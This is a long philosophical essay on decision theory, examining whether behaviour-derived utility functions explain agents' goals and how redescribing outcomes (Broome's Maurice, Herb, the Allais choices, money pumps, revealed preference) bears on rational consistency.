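Behaviour is a poor guide to utility even if we rule out made-to-measure functions. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, notes that the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world. A man who leaves his umbrella at home may not mind getting wet, or he may hate it and expect sunshine. We could test these explanations by showing him a forecast of rain. But a function that gives him a point for leaving the umbrella behind doesn't predict his response until we add what he would do after seeing the forecast.

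### Does the utility function do any work?

Soon after Dewey's draft appeared, a reader of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, cited his proof to argue that humans have utility functions. A critic there replied that humans have them only in a trivial sense, and compared the function to the target of the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a bullseye around the hole.

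The critic's main point was that such a function would not help a machine choose what to do. Suppose engineers want to build a utility maximiser that behaves like the walker. Before the machine can give an action its point, it must work out what she would do. It then labels that action 1, compares 1 with 0, and carries the action out. If the engineers removed the labelling and the comparison, the machine would behave in the same way.

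The defender replied that the machine wouldn't be a utility maximiser without those steps. The defender added that Dewey had claimed only that some utility maximiser behaves just as the agent does, so it didn't matter if the maximiser contained a copy of the agent.

That is a good defence of the proof, but it loses most of what people want from a utility function. The defender began by saying that humans *have* utility functions, which sounds like a discovery about what makes them act. If the claim is only that some function matches their behaviour, then a falling stone has a utility function too, with a point for each metre it falls.

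The critic also complained that one can calculate these functions only in hindsight. This is slightly too strong, because someone with a program's code could write down the function before running the program. But they could already predict the program's behaviour from the code, so the function would save them no work.

A utility function can summarise many preferences in a few numbers. If you obey the axioms, one number for each of the three holiday cities determines your preference between any two of the infinitely many lotteries over them. We could learn these numbers from a few questions and use them to predict your answers to new ones. The function for a sequence of ten answers takes all ten answers to specify and predicts only those ten.

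A machine that chose its actions by their utility would also have a different structure. In *Learning What to Value* (Tyler, 2011), a Usenet thread about Dewey's draft, Curt Welch wrote that such a machine would need hardware to calculate the expected value. One could then think of it as two machines, one that calculates values and one that picks actions to maximise the calculated value. If so, engineers could change what the machine does by altering the part that calculates values. In the machine that imitates the walker, that part has to contain her whole policy, so altering it just means giving the machine a different policy to copy.

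### Three agents without goals

Shah used three examples to distinguish agents that we can *describe* as maximising utility from agents that are goal-directed. One is the robot that constantly twitches. Another always chooses the action whose name begins with the letter "A". The last follows an enormous table that lists a randomly chosen action for every history.

The construction works for all three because their policies are deterministic. The robot gets a point for each twitch, the "A" agent for each action with the right initial, and the last agent for each action that matches its table. Yet none of them seems to be trying to bring anything about. The "A" agent is perhaps the clearest case. If its designers relabelled its options in French, it would start to buy things because the French for "buy" is *acheter*, even though the effects of buying would be the same as before.

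*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* denies that there is any particular way to exploit these agents, and that is right if we judge by the constructed utility function. A dealer could empty the "A" agent's bank account by asking it to accept or decline a series of terrible trades. But the agent gets a point each time it accepts and nothing for keeping its money, so this apparent money pump doesn't lower its utility. The case of the holidaymaker who paid $3 to get her own ticket back was different because we had been told what she preferred. Shah thinks it is hard to see the robot or the agent with the random table as having preferences at all, and if they have none, it makes little sense to speak of exploiting them.

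Shah argues that, in principle, these agents needn't be stupid. A robot might contain a part that predicts the future very accurately and can work out how to bring about all sorts of results, while the part that moves its limbs makes no use of this and just twitches. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but this doesn't follow from the mathematics of utility.

What do the three agents lack? Shah's companion essay, *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, suggests that when we say an agent has a goal, we mean to predict what it will do in new circumstances. Imagine two perfect players of noughts and crosses. One reads the rules and searches through the possible moves and replies to find the best move. The other looks up the right move for each position in a table. They play identically. If somebody then reverses the rules, so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the player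 that searches still plays perfectly, but the player with the table keeps making the old moves and loses to any reasonably competent opponent.

If we build a utility function from each player's moves under the old rules, both players get the same function, so we can't use it to predict which one will cope with the new rules. We could build larger functions that cover games under both sets of rules, and these would differ, but we would first have to see how each player responds to the change. If we instead assume that a player is trying to win, we can predict its response in advance, at least for the player that searches.

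*Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* acknowledges a gap in this account. We can also predict what the "A" agent will do in new circumstances, since it will look for an action beginning with "A". To exclude it, we have to say that choosing such actions isn't the right sort of goal, whereas promoting human well-being is. Shah wanted to draw the line there but did not know how to do so in theory. Wherever the line is drawn, we can't identify goal-directed agents by whether they can be described as maximising a utility function, because all the other agents can be too. Shah does expect an agent to be goal-directed most of the time if it contains an explicit utility function and acts to maximise it. Such a function would have to be fairly simple, and none of the three agents needs to contain one.

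### Agents that toss coins

Once the random table has been generated, the agent that uses it always does the same thing after the same history. An agent that tosses a coin whenever it has to choose may act differently after the same history, because its policy gives only the probability of each action.

Such a policy can be optimal, but it can never be the only optimal one. A policy that randomises is in effect a lottery over deterministic policies, so its expected utility is a weighted average of theirs:

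EU(random policy) = Σ p(π) × EU(π)

An average can't be higher than the highest number in it. It equals that number only if every policy with some chance of being used is equally good, in which case the agent could follow any of them and do just as well without flipping a coin.

Suppose an agent says yes nine times and tosses a coin for its tenth answer. We can make this optimal by giving utility 1 to both of the sequences it might produce and 0 to the others. But then saying yes all ten times is also optimal, and so is tossing a biased coin for the tenth answer. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin for all ten answers, all 1,024 sequences are possible, so they must all have the same utility for its behaviour to be optimal. Shah's claim that every policy maximises some utility function still holds, but this second agent maximises only constant functions, which make every policy optimal.

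*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves something similar for agents that get rewards for the states they visit. Whatever the rewards are, at least one optimal policy never randomises. An optimal policy can also combine any best action in one state with any best action in another, so an agent with two best actions in one state and three in another has six optimal policies that never randomise.

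In practice this limit is easy to get around. Most computers produce "random" numbers by applying a formula to a starting number. If we count the starting number as part of the history, the agent's policy is deterministic, and the construction again makes that policy uniquely best.

### Preferences between gambles

The construction starts from what an agent does, so it doesn't help someone whose stated preferences between gambles violate one of the axioms.

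Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She prefers a certain trip to Bangkok to an 80% chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise. But she prefers a 20% chance of Cardiff to a 25% chance of Bangkok, again with Amsterdam otherwise. Let Amsterdam have utility 0 and Cardiff 1. Her first preference means that Bangkok's utility must be more than 0.8. Her second means that a quarter of Bangkok's utility must be less than 0.2, so Bangkok's utility must be less than 0.8. No utility function on the three cities fits both preferences. She has violated independence, because each option in the second choice is a one-in-four chance of the matching option in the first, with Amsterdam otherwise.

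Suppose a travel agent offers her the certain trip one week and the long shots the next, and she chooses as she said she would. Her behaviour is then a history of two actions. If we define a utility function that gives her a point for each of those actions, she has maximised it. But the points are now for picking particular tickets rather than for going to particular cities.

Shah explains the difference by noting that most of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are about lotteries. If we know an agent's policy and the world is deterministic, we know which history will result, and we never see the agent rank one lottery against another. The only remaining requirement is that its preferences among histories be transitive, which we can easily satisfy by ranking the history it chose above the ones it didn't.

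The axioms can still rule out some preferences when the outcomes are whole histories, which Levine's statement of the theorem allows. If we replaced the three cities with three entire lives, described in full detail, the traveller could rank gambles between them in the same inconsistent way, and no utility function on those lives would fit her ranking. But we would have to ask her for that ranking, because she will live only one of the lives, and whatever she does in it will maximise some function over histories.

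## Can redescribing the outcomes rescue any inconsistent preference?

If a traveller's preferences between gambles fit no utility function on three cities, she can reply that she cares about more than which city she visits. Perhaps she likes certainty, so a guaranteed trip to Bangkok is worth more to her than the same trip won in a lottery. If we list the two trips as separate outcomes, her preferences may be consistent. Decision theorists call this redescription, and philosophers also call it reindividuation. John Broome argued in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that if people may redescribe outcomes however they like, they can make any preferences look consistent, even circular ones.

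### Moderate and extreme Humeans

Broome aimed his argument at what he calls the Humean view, which he defines in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) as the belief that no preference can be irrational. An extreme Humean believes only this, while a moderate Humean adds that a person cannot rationally hold certain preferences together, although each would be fine on its own.

Moderate Humeans recognise two kinds of constraint. The first connects means with ends. Suppose you would rather be in Cardiff than Amsterdam, and you have no preference between the train and the ferry in themselves. If the train goes to Cardiff and the ferry to Amsterdam, it is irrational to prefer the ferry. The second is consistency, which includes transitivity and the other axioms of decision theory. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) treats the usual theory of rational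 choice as a precise statement of moderate Humeanism.

Someone who takes the ferry anyway may not be breaking the rule about means, because they may simply like ferries. Broome found that apparent violations of the rule about consistency can be explained away similarly.

### Maurice's holiday

Broome's traveller, Maurice, has three places to spend his time, and we ask him about them two at a time.

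| Choice | Maurice prefers | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home | Visiting cities bores him |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome | Mountaineering frightens him |
| Mountaineering or home | Mountaineering | Staying at home would be cowardly |

His preferences form a cycle, so he seems to violate transitivity, but his reasons make sense. He doesn't feel like a coward when he chooses Rome over the mountains, because he sees that as the cultured choice.

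Maurice can say that "home" is really two outcomes. Staying at home after turning down Rome is pleasant, but staying at home after turning down the mountains is shameful. His ranking, from best to worst, is then:

1. home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, having turned down the mountains

All three of his choices fit this ranking, and the circle has gone.

We often accept this kind of explanation. In an example of Amartya Sen's, a guest picks a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. But she takes the small apple over the big one, because her host will get whatever she leaves. Nobody would call her irrational, since she cares about manners as well as fruit.

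Herb, an investor in Filipović's paper, is harder to excuse. He wants only a good return on his money, and he can buy shares in Fiat, Renault or Volkswagen. He hates the idea of buying Fiat instead of Volkswagen, or Volkswagen instead of Renault, but he likes the idea of buying Fiat instead of Renault. So he prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. If "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" are different outcomes, Herb's preferences are as transitive as Maurice's.

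Redescribing the outcomes can rescue any circular preference. Three options form three pairs, so there are 2³ = 8 ways to prefer one member of each pair to the other. Two of these are circular, and transitivity excludes them. With ten options, transitivity excludes all but about one pattern in ten million. But suppose we treat an option as a different outcome depending on which alternative was turned down for it, so that A chosen over B is a different outcome from A chosen over C. Then no outcome appears in two different choices, and transitivity excludes nothing, because it applies only when two preferences share an outcome.

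### The Allais choices

Redescribing the outcomes can rescue the other axioms too. The economist Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people seem to violate independence. In the version in Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone draws a ball from an urn of 80 red balls, 19 green and 1 blue. You choose first between A and B, then between C and D.

| Option | Red (80%) | Green (19%) | Blue (1%) |
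|---|---|---|---|
| A | £0 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| B | £0 | £1,200 | £0 |
| C | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| D | £1,000 | £1,200 | £0 |

Many people prefer B to A. They will probably win nothing either way, and a 19% chance of £1,200 looks better than a 20% chance of £1,000. But the same people prefer C to D, because C guarantees them £1,000. If £0 has utility 0, the two preferences require:

B over A: 0.19 × u(£1,200) > 0.20 × u(£1,000)

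C over D: u(£1,000) > 0.80 × u(£1,000) + 0.19 × u(£1,200)

Subtracting 0.80 × u(£1,000) from both sides of the second line gives 0.20 × u(£1,000) > 0.19 × u(£1,200), which contradicts the first line. So no utility function on sums of money fits both preferences. The two choices differ only in what a red ball pays, and within each choice it pays the same whichever option you take.

If you chose D and draw the blue ball, you gave up a certain £1,000 and got nothing, and you will probably regret it. If you chose B, you had an 81% chance of getting nothing anyway. So we might list "nothing, with bitter regret" as a separate outcome. Let £1,000 have utility 100, £1,200 have 110, plain nothing have 0, and nothing with bitter regret have −100. A is then worth 20, B 20.9, C 100 and D 99.9, so B beats A and C beats D. The regret has to be severe, because on these numbers a utility above −90 would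 put D ahead of C.

So far this is a claim about people's feelings, and it could be false. But Schwarz then imagines that you die before anyone draws the ball, and that the money goes to your children, who will never know what you chose. Nobody will regret anything, yet you may still prefer C to D because you dislike risk. Schwarz therefore suggests adding "took an avoidable risk" to the outcome. The outcomes now differ in what else the person could have chosen, as Maurice's two ways of staying at home do.

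If we redescribe the outcomes to save the axioms, we lose a standard way of measuring utility and a standard argument for maximising it. Schwarz borrows a case from the economist Mark Machina in which a mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather toss a coin for it than give it directly to either child, because that is fairer. The toss can't have a higher expected utility than both of its results, unless "Abbie gets the treat by a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abbie simply gets the treat". But von Neumann's way of measuring utility requires us to ask the mother about lotteries over all her outcomes, including a lottery between simply giving the treat to Abbie and simply giving it to Ben. That lottery is impossible, because whoever won would have got the treat by chance.

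### Requirements of indifference

Broome thought there had to be limits on redescribing outcomes, and he proposed two ways of stating them. Both use what he called a justifier, which is a difference between two outcomes that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The first counts outcomes as different only if they differ by a justifier. The second lets people divide outcomes as finely as they like, but requires them to be indifferent between outcomes that do not differ by a justifier. Broome called this second limit a rational requirement of indifference.

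The two rules have the same effect. Suppose that the alternative on offer alongside Fiat shares is not a justifier. Under the counting rule, Herb has only one Fiat outcome, so his preferences are still circular. Under the indifference rule, he has two Fiat outcomes but must value them equally, and he can't do that while ranking one above Renault and the other below Volkswagen.

A moderate Humean would presumably like to say this about Herb, but Broome argues that she can't. Herb's ranking of the four outcomes is consistent, so none of his other preferences could show that he is wrong to prefer one kind of Fiat to the other. Anyone who criticises that preference has to say that the difference isn't worth caring about. They would then be condemning a single preference on its own, which Humeans believe nobody can do.

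In Broome's own theory, a difference is a justifier only if it makes one outcome better or worse than the other. Whether Maurice is rational therefore depends on whether turning down the mountains really is cowardly, not just on whether it bothers him. Broome thinks there are truths about goodness that can settle such questions. In his book chapter *The Coherence of Good* (1991), he argues that the relation "better than" obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.

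Broome concluded that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean". She ceases to be one if she accepts requirements of indifference. If she rejects them, she has to allow any pattern of practical preferences, Broome's term for preferences between options that a person could actually choose between. Korsgaard thought instrumentalists face a similar choice, and must either accept some requirements on ends or settle for a principle that nobody can break.

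It is hard to say which differences are justifiers. Filipović changes the story so that Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains at home, and would feel silly doing so if he had just turned down a chance to climb one. Filipović asks why, if feeling silly is a justifier, Herb's hatred of certain pairings is not one too, since both are unpleasant feelings that a particular alternative causes. Broome would then seem to need a list of the feelings that reason permits. If feeling silly is not a justifier, Maurice could fairly ask why he should be rational when that would mean accepting an option he likes less.

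### Choices that nobody can face

Several philosophers have tried to rescue the moderate Humean, including James Dreier in *Rational preference* (1996), because he thought that Humeanism had "very strong attractions". His answer depends on the comparisons that redescription creates. If Maurice prefers turning down Rome and staying at home over going to Rome, and going to Rome over mountaineering, then transitivity requires him to prefer turning down Rome and staying at home over mountaineering. He could never face that choice, because if mountaineering were the alternative to staying at home, he would be turning down mountaineering and not Rome.

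Dreier thought Maurice could still have a preference between climbing and staying at home without shame, because he can imagine both and ask himself which he would like more. If he would rather stay at home, his preferences are transitive. If he would rather climb, they are still inconsistent even after "home" is split into two outcomes. Dreier also said that Maurice would be irrational if he had never noticed the circle in his preferences, or if he had noticed it but didn't care how staying at home was related to the particular alternative.

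Mamou (2018) objects in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* with the case of Mauricette, who has the same circle of preferences as Maurice but for different reasons. She chooses mountaineering over home because she loves skiing, and Rome over mountaineering because she loves the city. But she chooses home over Rome because being in Italy makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed home. She would still rather ski even if she could stay home without shame, so she fails the test that Maurice passes, though she seems just as reasonable.

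This shows that Dreier's test needs more care, but perhaps doesn't show that it fails. For Mauricette, Rome is the outcome that needs splitting. If we ask whether she would prefer Rome without homesickness to a quiet time at home, she will presumably say yes. Mamou expects a repair of this sort, and complains that people would then have to examine all their preferences about impossible choices before they could claim to be rational.

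Filipović's objection is more serious. Herb might have all the imaginary preferences that Dreier requires. He probably prefers Fiat-instead-of-Renault to Volkswagen, for instance. He would then pass Dreier's test, but Filipović can't see how a few extra preferences about impossible choices make Herb's real ones less circular.

Dreier shows that transitivity can still exclude some states of mind. But it doesn't exclude any behaviour, because Maurice makes the same three choices whether he passes the test or fails it. Dreier's answer doesn't refute Broome's conclusion, which was only about practical preferences.

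### Who decides what the outcomes are?

Mamou thinks Broome blames decision theory for something outside its subject. When a textbook problem about bets on the colour of a ball lists only sums of money as outcomes, the list is right only if you don't care about the colour for its own sake. Leonard Savage, who developed one of the standard versions of the theory, wanted a description that would "leave no relevant aspect undescribed". Mamou calls the assumption that a description meets this standard the relevance claim.

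Maurice can't make the relevance claim for both of his lists. His preferences are inconsistent if the list with three outcomes includes everything he cares about, but consistent if he needs the list with four. Decision theorists can assess his preferences once they have the right list, but choosing it isn't their job. Mamou would leave that to a separate theory of representation, and he accuses Broome of a category mistake.

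He gives another example, in which a disease is expected to kill 600 people. When psychologists offered people a programme that would save 200, most chose it over a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. When the psychologists described the same two programmes by the number who would die, most chose the gamble. We usually call this inconsistent, but it is only inconsistent if being saved and not dying are the same thing to the people choosing, which the axioms don't determine.

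Mamou also considers whether Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory avoids the problem. Jeffrey defined the value of a vague option as the expected value of the specific ways it could turn out. Suppose Maurice values home without cowardice at 10, Rome at 6, mountaineering at 4 and home with cowardice at 0. He is sure that staying home won't be cowardly when the alternative is Rome, so "home" is worth 10, and sure that it will be when the alternative is mountaineering, so "home" is worth 0. His preferences are still circular if we call both options "home", and we still have to decide whether to include cowardice in the description.

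Philip Pettit had already argued that decision theorists must rely on our everyday understanding of what moves people to settle when two outcomes count as the same. According to Mamou, Pettit's *Decision theory and folk psychology* (1991) starts from the idea that people want options because of their properties. For example, John wants to see a film tonight, but going would disappoint his mother, so he both wants and does not want to go. Decision theorists start from his attitude to the whole evening and have no rule of their own for when two evenings count as the same outcome. Mamou agrees that the theory is incomplete but finds no argument for relying on everyday psychology.

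Filipović replies to Mamou that the relevance claim doesn't exclude anyone. Herb knows which pairings he hates and they matter to him, so his own list would have two Fiats on it. Banning outcomes that mention the rejected alternative wouldn't help much either. Herb could say that Italian shares are bound to do worse than German ones because of Italy's subordination to Germany in the Second World War, and that this occurs to him only when he sees the two together.

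Filipović blames what he calls double evaluation. A person's interests determine how he ranks the outcomes, and if they also determine what the outcomes are, the ranking will nearly always fit. The alternative is to override the person's interests when deciding which outcomes are distinct, which requires a kind of judgement that Broome said a Humean can't make. Mamou concedes that he hasn't shown that Humeanism is safe when we choose the description. The Humean still has to answer Broome's question, though it now arises in a different theory.

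### Selling Maurice his own holiday

Could we use a money pump to decide which list is right? Suppose Maurice starts with a place on the mountaineering trip. He pays a dealer $1 to swap it for a ticket to Rome, then another $1 to stay at home instead. The dealer then offers him the mountaineering place again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, because he could go mountaineering, so he pays a third dollar and is back where he started. His preferences over the finely described outcomes are transitive, but he has still lost $3.

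Broome thought this was unfair to Maurice, "as though you stole his shirt and then sold it back to him". Before the last offer, Maurice could stay at home without being cowardly, and the offer itself made staying at home cowardly. Filipović answers that the dealer knew nothing that Maurice didn't know, so if transitivity is supposed to protect people from dealers, it should protect Maurice from this one.

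Maurice could in fact protect himself by thinking ahead. If he knew about all three offers, he would stop at Rome. The same is true of people whose preferences are really circular, as Schwarz points out, but he also describes a series of offers that catches them even if they foresee everything. In Maurice's case it would go like this:

1. He can pay a penny to stay at home, or wait.
2. If he waits, he can go to Rome, or wait again.
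3. If he waits again, he can go mountaineering or stay at home for nothing.

Maurice reasons backwards. At the third step he would go mountaineering. So at the second he would really be choosing between Rome and mountaineering, and he would choose Rome. So at the first he is really choosing between home and Rome, and he pays the penny. If home is just home, he has paid for something he could have had for nothing, which is a dominated strategy. But if there are two kinds of home, he has made a sensible purchase. To stay at home for nothing he would have had to turn down the mountains, and for a penny he avoided being asked. (He might of course think that avoiding the question is cowardly too.)

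We therefore can't tell whether Maurice has suffered an avoidable loss until we know what he cares about, so we can't use the pump to find out what he cares about. Filipović (2023), in *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments*, argues that this forces anyone who accepts Mamou's reply either to agree with Broome or to give up money pumps as a reason for obeying the axioms.

Filipović prefers to define outcomes as the goods that people can choose and exchange, such as a ticket to Rome, regardless of what they turned down. On this definition, Maurice's preferences are circular, and Filipović concludes that rationality does not require transitivity in every situation. Someone in Maurice's position could take the first option that seems good enough, and would then have no reason to keep trading. Filipović adds that a review of more than 100 studies of people who violated the axioms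 found no evidence that anyone had turned them into money pumps. This offers Maurice some reassurance, but it does not give a Humean the universal rule of consistency she wanted.

### Finding the list without looking at choices

Mamou's reply requires there to be a fact about what Maurice cares about. A believer in revealed preference might say that to care about something is just to choose differently because of it. By that test, Maurice cares what the alternative is, because he chooses home over Rome but not over mountaineering. But so does anyone whose choices run in a circle, including Herb. We could then always cite the circle as proof that the person needed a longer list, and cite the longer list to show that the circle was harmless.

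Watching Maurice make other choices would help a little. If he is really worried about cowardice, he should be happy to stay at home when an avalanche has closed the mountains, and he should probably agree to go white-water rafting, however much it frightens him. Pettit's properties help here because boredom, fear and shame explain Maurice's three choices and suggest what he would do in a fourth. But these predictions assume that his reasons carry over from one case to the next. If he refused to go rafting, a determined defender could list "home, having turned down rafting" as another outcome. Schwarz accepts that such a defence is always available.

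He doesn't think this makes the theory useless. Many respectable scientific theories can't be tested without further assumptions, and we often have good evidence about what people want. We can safely assume that players at the world chess championship want to win, and on that assumption we can judge that one of them has chosen badly. Similarly, we could ask Maurice why he is going climbing, or notice that he is embarrassed when a friend mentions the trip he refused. Maurice might be lying or deceiving himself, but then his explanation would be false, and the Humean needs an explanation that can be false.

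With that kind of evidence, the Humean can criticise Herb without relying on Broome's view. Herb says he wants only a good return. Fiat shares pay the same whether the alternative was Renault or Volkswagen, so by his own standard he should be indifferent between the two Fiat outcomes. This requirement comes from his end, and nobody has to judge whether that end is worth having. If Herb turned out to care about the pairings for their own sake, more than he cared about money, the Humean would have to withdraw her criticism, though Broome could still say that he was wrong to care.

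Broome is therefore right about a Humean who has only people's choices to go on. A Humean who thinks there are further facts about what people care about can call some preferences inconsistent, but can't always identify them from choices alone. Another man might make all the same choices as Maurice without caring whether he was a coward or having any other reason to distinguish one stay at home from another. His preferences would be irrational, although Maurice's would not.

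## How far does the parallel hold?

Maurice's choices don't show whether he cares about cowardice, and Hubin's Amelia can start quarrels without wanting them. Both disputes began when somebody tried to infer what people care about from what they do, so perhaps Korsgaard and the decision theorists described the same problem in different terms.

### Premise by premise

Korsgaard's argument is about having an end, and the decision theorists' argument is about having a preference. In both, three premises about the attitude together imply that nobody can break the rule.

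| Premise | Ends | Preferences | Who rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct settles the attitude | What a person does settles what he wants most | An agent's utility function is whichever one fits its behaviour | Hubin, Wallace, Mamou |
| The attitude can be about anything | Avoiding a needle can be an end, and so can staying in bed | An outcome can include the rejected alternative, or a whole history | Broome, Filipović |
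| The rule depends on the attitude | Take the means to your own ends | Maximise your own utility | Korsgaard |

The conclusion depends on all three. Howard refuses an injection that would make him well. If health is his end whatever he does, his refusal is a failure. If his conduct settles his ends, but only health, wealth and friendship can be ends, his refusal is still a failure because it serves none of them. And if reason required everyone to look after their health, he would be wrong to refuse even if he cared only about needles. The holidaymaker who paid $3 to get her own ticket back is in a similar position. Even if her choices simply are her preferences, no utility function fits them when the only outcomes are the three cities.

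Korsgaard and Shah each leave one of the premises unstated. Korsgaard says that, for the empiricist, conduct settles ends. She doesn't state that anything can be an end, but she relies on it, because otherwise getting away from a needle might not qualify as one. Shah says that utility can depend on anything in a history. But he proves only that every policy fits some utility function, not that this function is the agent's own. The walker with the strange umbrella policy maximises the function built from that policy, but she falls short on countless others, and one of those may describe what she wants. To conclude that she can't go wrong, we have to add that having preferences is nothing more than behaving in a way that some function fits.

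The replies to the two arguments also correspond. Some appeal to something other than conduct. Hubin appeals to what people value in itself, Wallace to what they have decided, and Mamou to the features of an outcome that matter to them. The preferences between impossible choices that Dreier discussed in *Rational preference* are not conduct either. Broome and Filipović limit what a preference can be about. Korsgaard thinks reason requires certain ends of us, so someone who lacked them would be at fault however well he pursued his other ends. Broome perhaps belongs with her too, since his requirements of indifference apply to people whatever they care about.

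### Preference as choice

Hubin brings the two arguments together through the doctrine of revealed preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Paul Samuelson gave the doctrine its most explicit form in 1938, when psychologists were also growing suspicious of mental concepts and looking for behavioural replacements. Hubin points out that the slogan "choice reveals preference" is really a claim about what preferences are, although it sounds like a claim only about the evidence for them.

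Sen (1977) wrote in *Rational Fools* that if your utility is just a numerical record of your choices, "you can hardly escape maximizing your own utility, except through inconsistency". He called the resulting picture of human beings "definitional egoism".

Sen also thought the word "reveal" was awkward for the doctrine. As Piper explains in *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, a choice can reveal a preference only if there is some inner state for it to reveal, and then we can ask whether the choice does reveal it. Someone may choose a thing in order to hide what he wants. Piper adds that a determined theorist can explain this too, by saying that the man most wanted to hide his preferences and has succeeded.

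Sen made an exception for people such as the holidaymaker, whose choices run in a circle. Hubin thinks that even they aren't an exception. "Behavior is a part of nature", he writes, and there can't be contradictions in nature. If a woman takes B over A on Monday and A over B on Tuesday, both choices happened, so they can't contradict each other. To find an inconsistency, we must assume that she faced the same options on both days and that her preferences hadn't changed, and we can't learn either of these things from her behaviour.

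Hubin's example is a spa with a Jacuzzi, a sauna and a swimming pool, where entering any room costs a dollar. Arnold arrives tired from work and pays a dollar to sit in the Jacuzzi. He pays another dollar for the sauna, another for a workout in the pool, and then, tired again, another to go back to the Jacuzzi. He is now three dollars poorer than when he first sat there, but nobody would call him a money pump. We can easily think of preferences that make sense of his evening.

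According to Hubin, nothing in Arnold's behaviour distinguishes him from someone with circular preferences. We condemn someone who is money-pumped because we refuse to believe that any intelligible preferences lie behind the trades. But a believer in revealed preference has to infer such preferences anyway, perhaps a desire to own each of the three objects for a short time. Hubin concludes that on the revealed-preference definition, you can't fail to maximise your own utility.

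The two men do have different dispositions. If the attendants hurried them through the rooms too fast to get wet, Arnold would stop paying and the money pump wouldn't. This shows that their utility functions differ. But each man's dispositions amount to a policy, and some utility function fits any policy. We may be able to use their dispositions to work out which function fits each man, but never to show that either has failed to maximise his own.

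Hubin also thinks revealed preference is useless for prediction. Arnold's move to the sauna shows what he prefers in exactly that situation. It doesn't show whether the heat, the hour or the company mattered to him, so we can't say what he will do tomorrow, and nothing he does tomorrow could be inconsistent with that preference. Utilities that merely summarise behaviour can't explain it either. Hubin blames these problems on the definition of preference, not on instrumentalism. Adapting a remark of John Stuart Mill's, he says that any standard of rationality will work badly if combined with crude behaviourism.

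Hubin then treats Korsgaard's Hume as another revealed-preference theorist, because this Hume also equates what people want most with what they do. If Hubin is right, the empiricist and the economist make the same mistake, and both can correct it by no longer equating the two.

### Consistent with what?

Hubin says that matters are worse than Sen recognised, but he was discussing Sen's 1977 essay. Sen went much further in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), where he argued that we can't determine whether someone's choices are consistent without referring to something outside those choices, such as objectives, values or norms.

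Bossert and Suzumura (2008) discuss two of Amartya Sen's examples in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*. A guest leaves an apple in the basket when it is the last one, but takes it when there are two. Someone else would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home after hearing that the acquaintance is also offering cocaine. In both cases, adding an option that the person doesn't take reverses their choice between the original two options, which violates the standard axioms. Yet the guest is being polite, and the person invited to tea has learned something about the host.

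Bossert and Suzumura accommodate the polite guest by representing a norm as a list of pairs, each containing a menu and an option that the norm forbids people to take from that menu. The guest's norm has one entry, which forbids the apple when the menu is "this apple or nothing". They then ask whether each chosen option is at least as good as everything else the norm allows. The guest passes, so we can call her choices consistent.

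Bossert and Suzumura don't restrict where norms come from, though they say they aren't recommending arbitrary ones. We could therefore use the familiar trick of watching someone's choices and then writing a norm that forbids everything they didn't choose. Their choices would then fit a preference relation that is indifferent between all options, since the only permitted options would be the ones they took. Appealing to a norm therefore works only if we have some other reason to think the person follows it. We have such a reason in the case of the last apple, because many people were taught as children to leave it.

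### A trader and three paintings

A trader owns a landscape. In one day, she pays a dealer $1 to swap it for a portrait, then $1 to swap the portrait for a still life, then $1 to swap the still life for the original landscape. At least three explanations of her behaviour are consistent with these trades.

| Account | What she wanted | What she got for $3 |
|---|---|---|
| She made an error | A painting she liked, for as little money as possible | Nothing |
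| Her ends changed | B at first, then C, then A | The painting she wanted each time |
| She had one end for the whole day | To live with each painting for a few hours | What she had planned |

If she made an error, she had the same aim all day and would have served it better by refusing every offer. Perhaps she looked only at the two paintings in front of her and never added up what she was spending. If her aims changed, she was fickle, but each purchase served the aim she had at the time. If she wanted to live with each painting for a few hours, she is like Arnold, and the $3 paid for that time.

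Decision theorists can't easily criticise the fickle trader. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2019), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, observe that the main requirements of choice theory are synchronic, meaning they apply to attitudes a person has at the same time. A trader who prefers B to A at noon and A to B in the evening never has both preferences at once, so her change of preference doesn't violate these requirements.

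Piper (2008), in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, compares people whose choices run in a circle with someone who says one thing and later denies it. We conclude that the speaker has changed her mind or is perhaps being irrational, and neither conclusion gives us a reason to revise logic. Piper thinks utility theory is less secure than logic. If we charitably find a ranking that someone's circular choices serve, we could do the same for anybody. If we call her irrational, a defender of the theory can reply that her ranking is the one that maximises her utility. Adopting transitivity as an axiom keeps circular rankings out of the theory, but it doesn't stop people from making circular choices.

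Piper's solution is to show that preferring A to C and C to A, at the same time and in the same respect, is as impossible as a statement being both true and false. This doesn't affect a trader whose ends changed, since she had her preferences at different times, or one who wanted the tour, since she wasn't comparing the paintings in the same respect. But it is an awkward way to describe an error, because nobody can be guilty of having preferences that are impossible to have. Piper would presumably have to say that a muddled trader has no genuine preference between the paintings, which is a different fault from having inconsistent preferences.

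To decide between the three accounts, we would need to know whether the trader wanted the same thing all day, and whether she wanted a painting or a sequence of paintings. If she wanted a painting at a good price all day, she made an error. If she wanted the sequence all day, she did what she set out to do. If she wanted something different at each swap, her ends changed. We can't establish either fact from the receipts, but we might from other evidence. For example, she may have told a friend beforehand that she planned to try all three, or she may wince when she counts her money.

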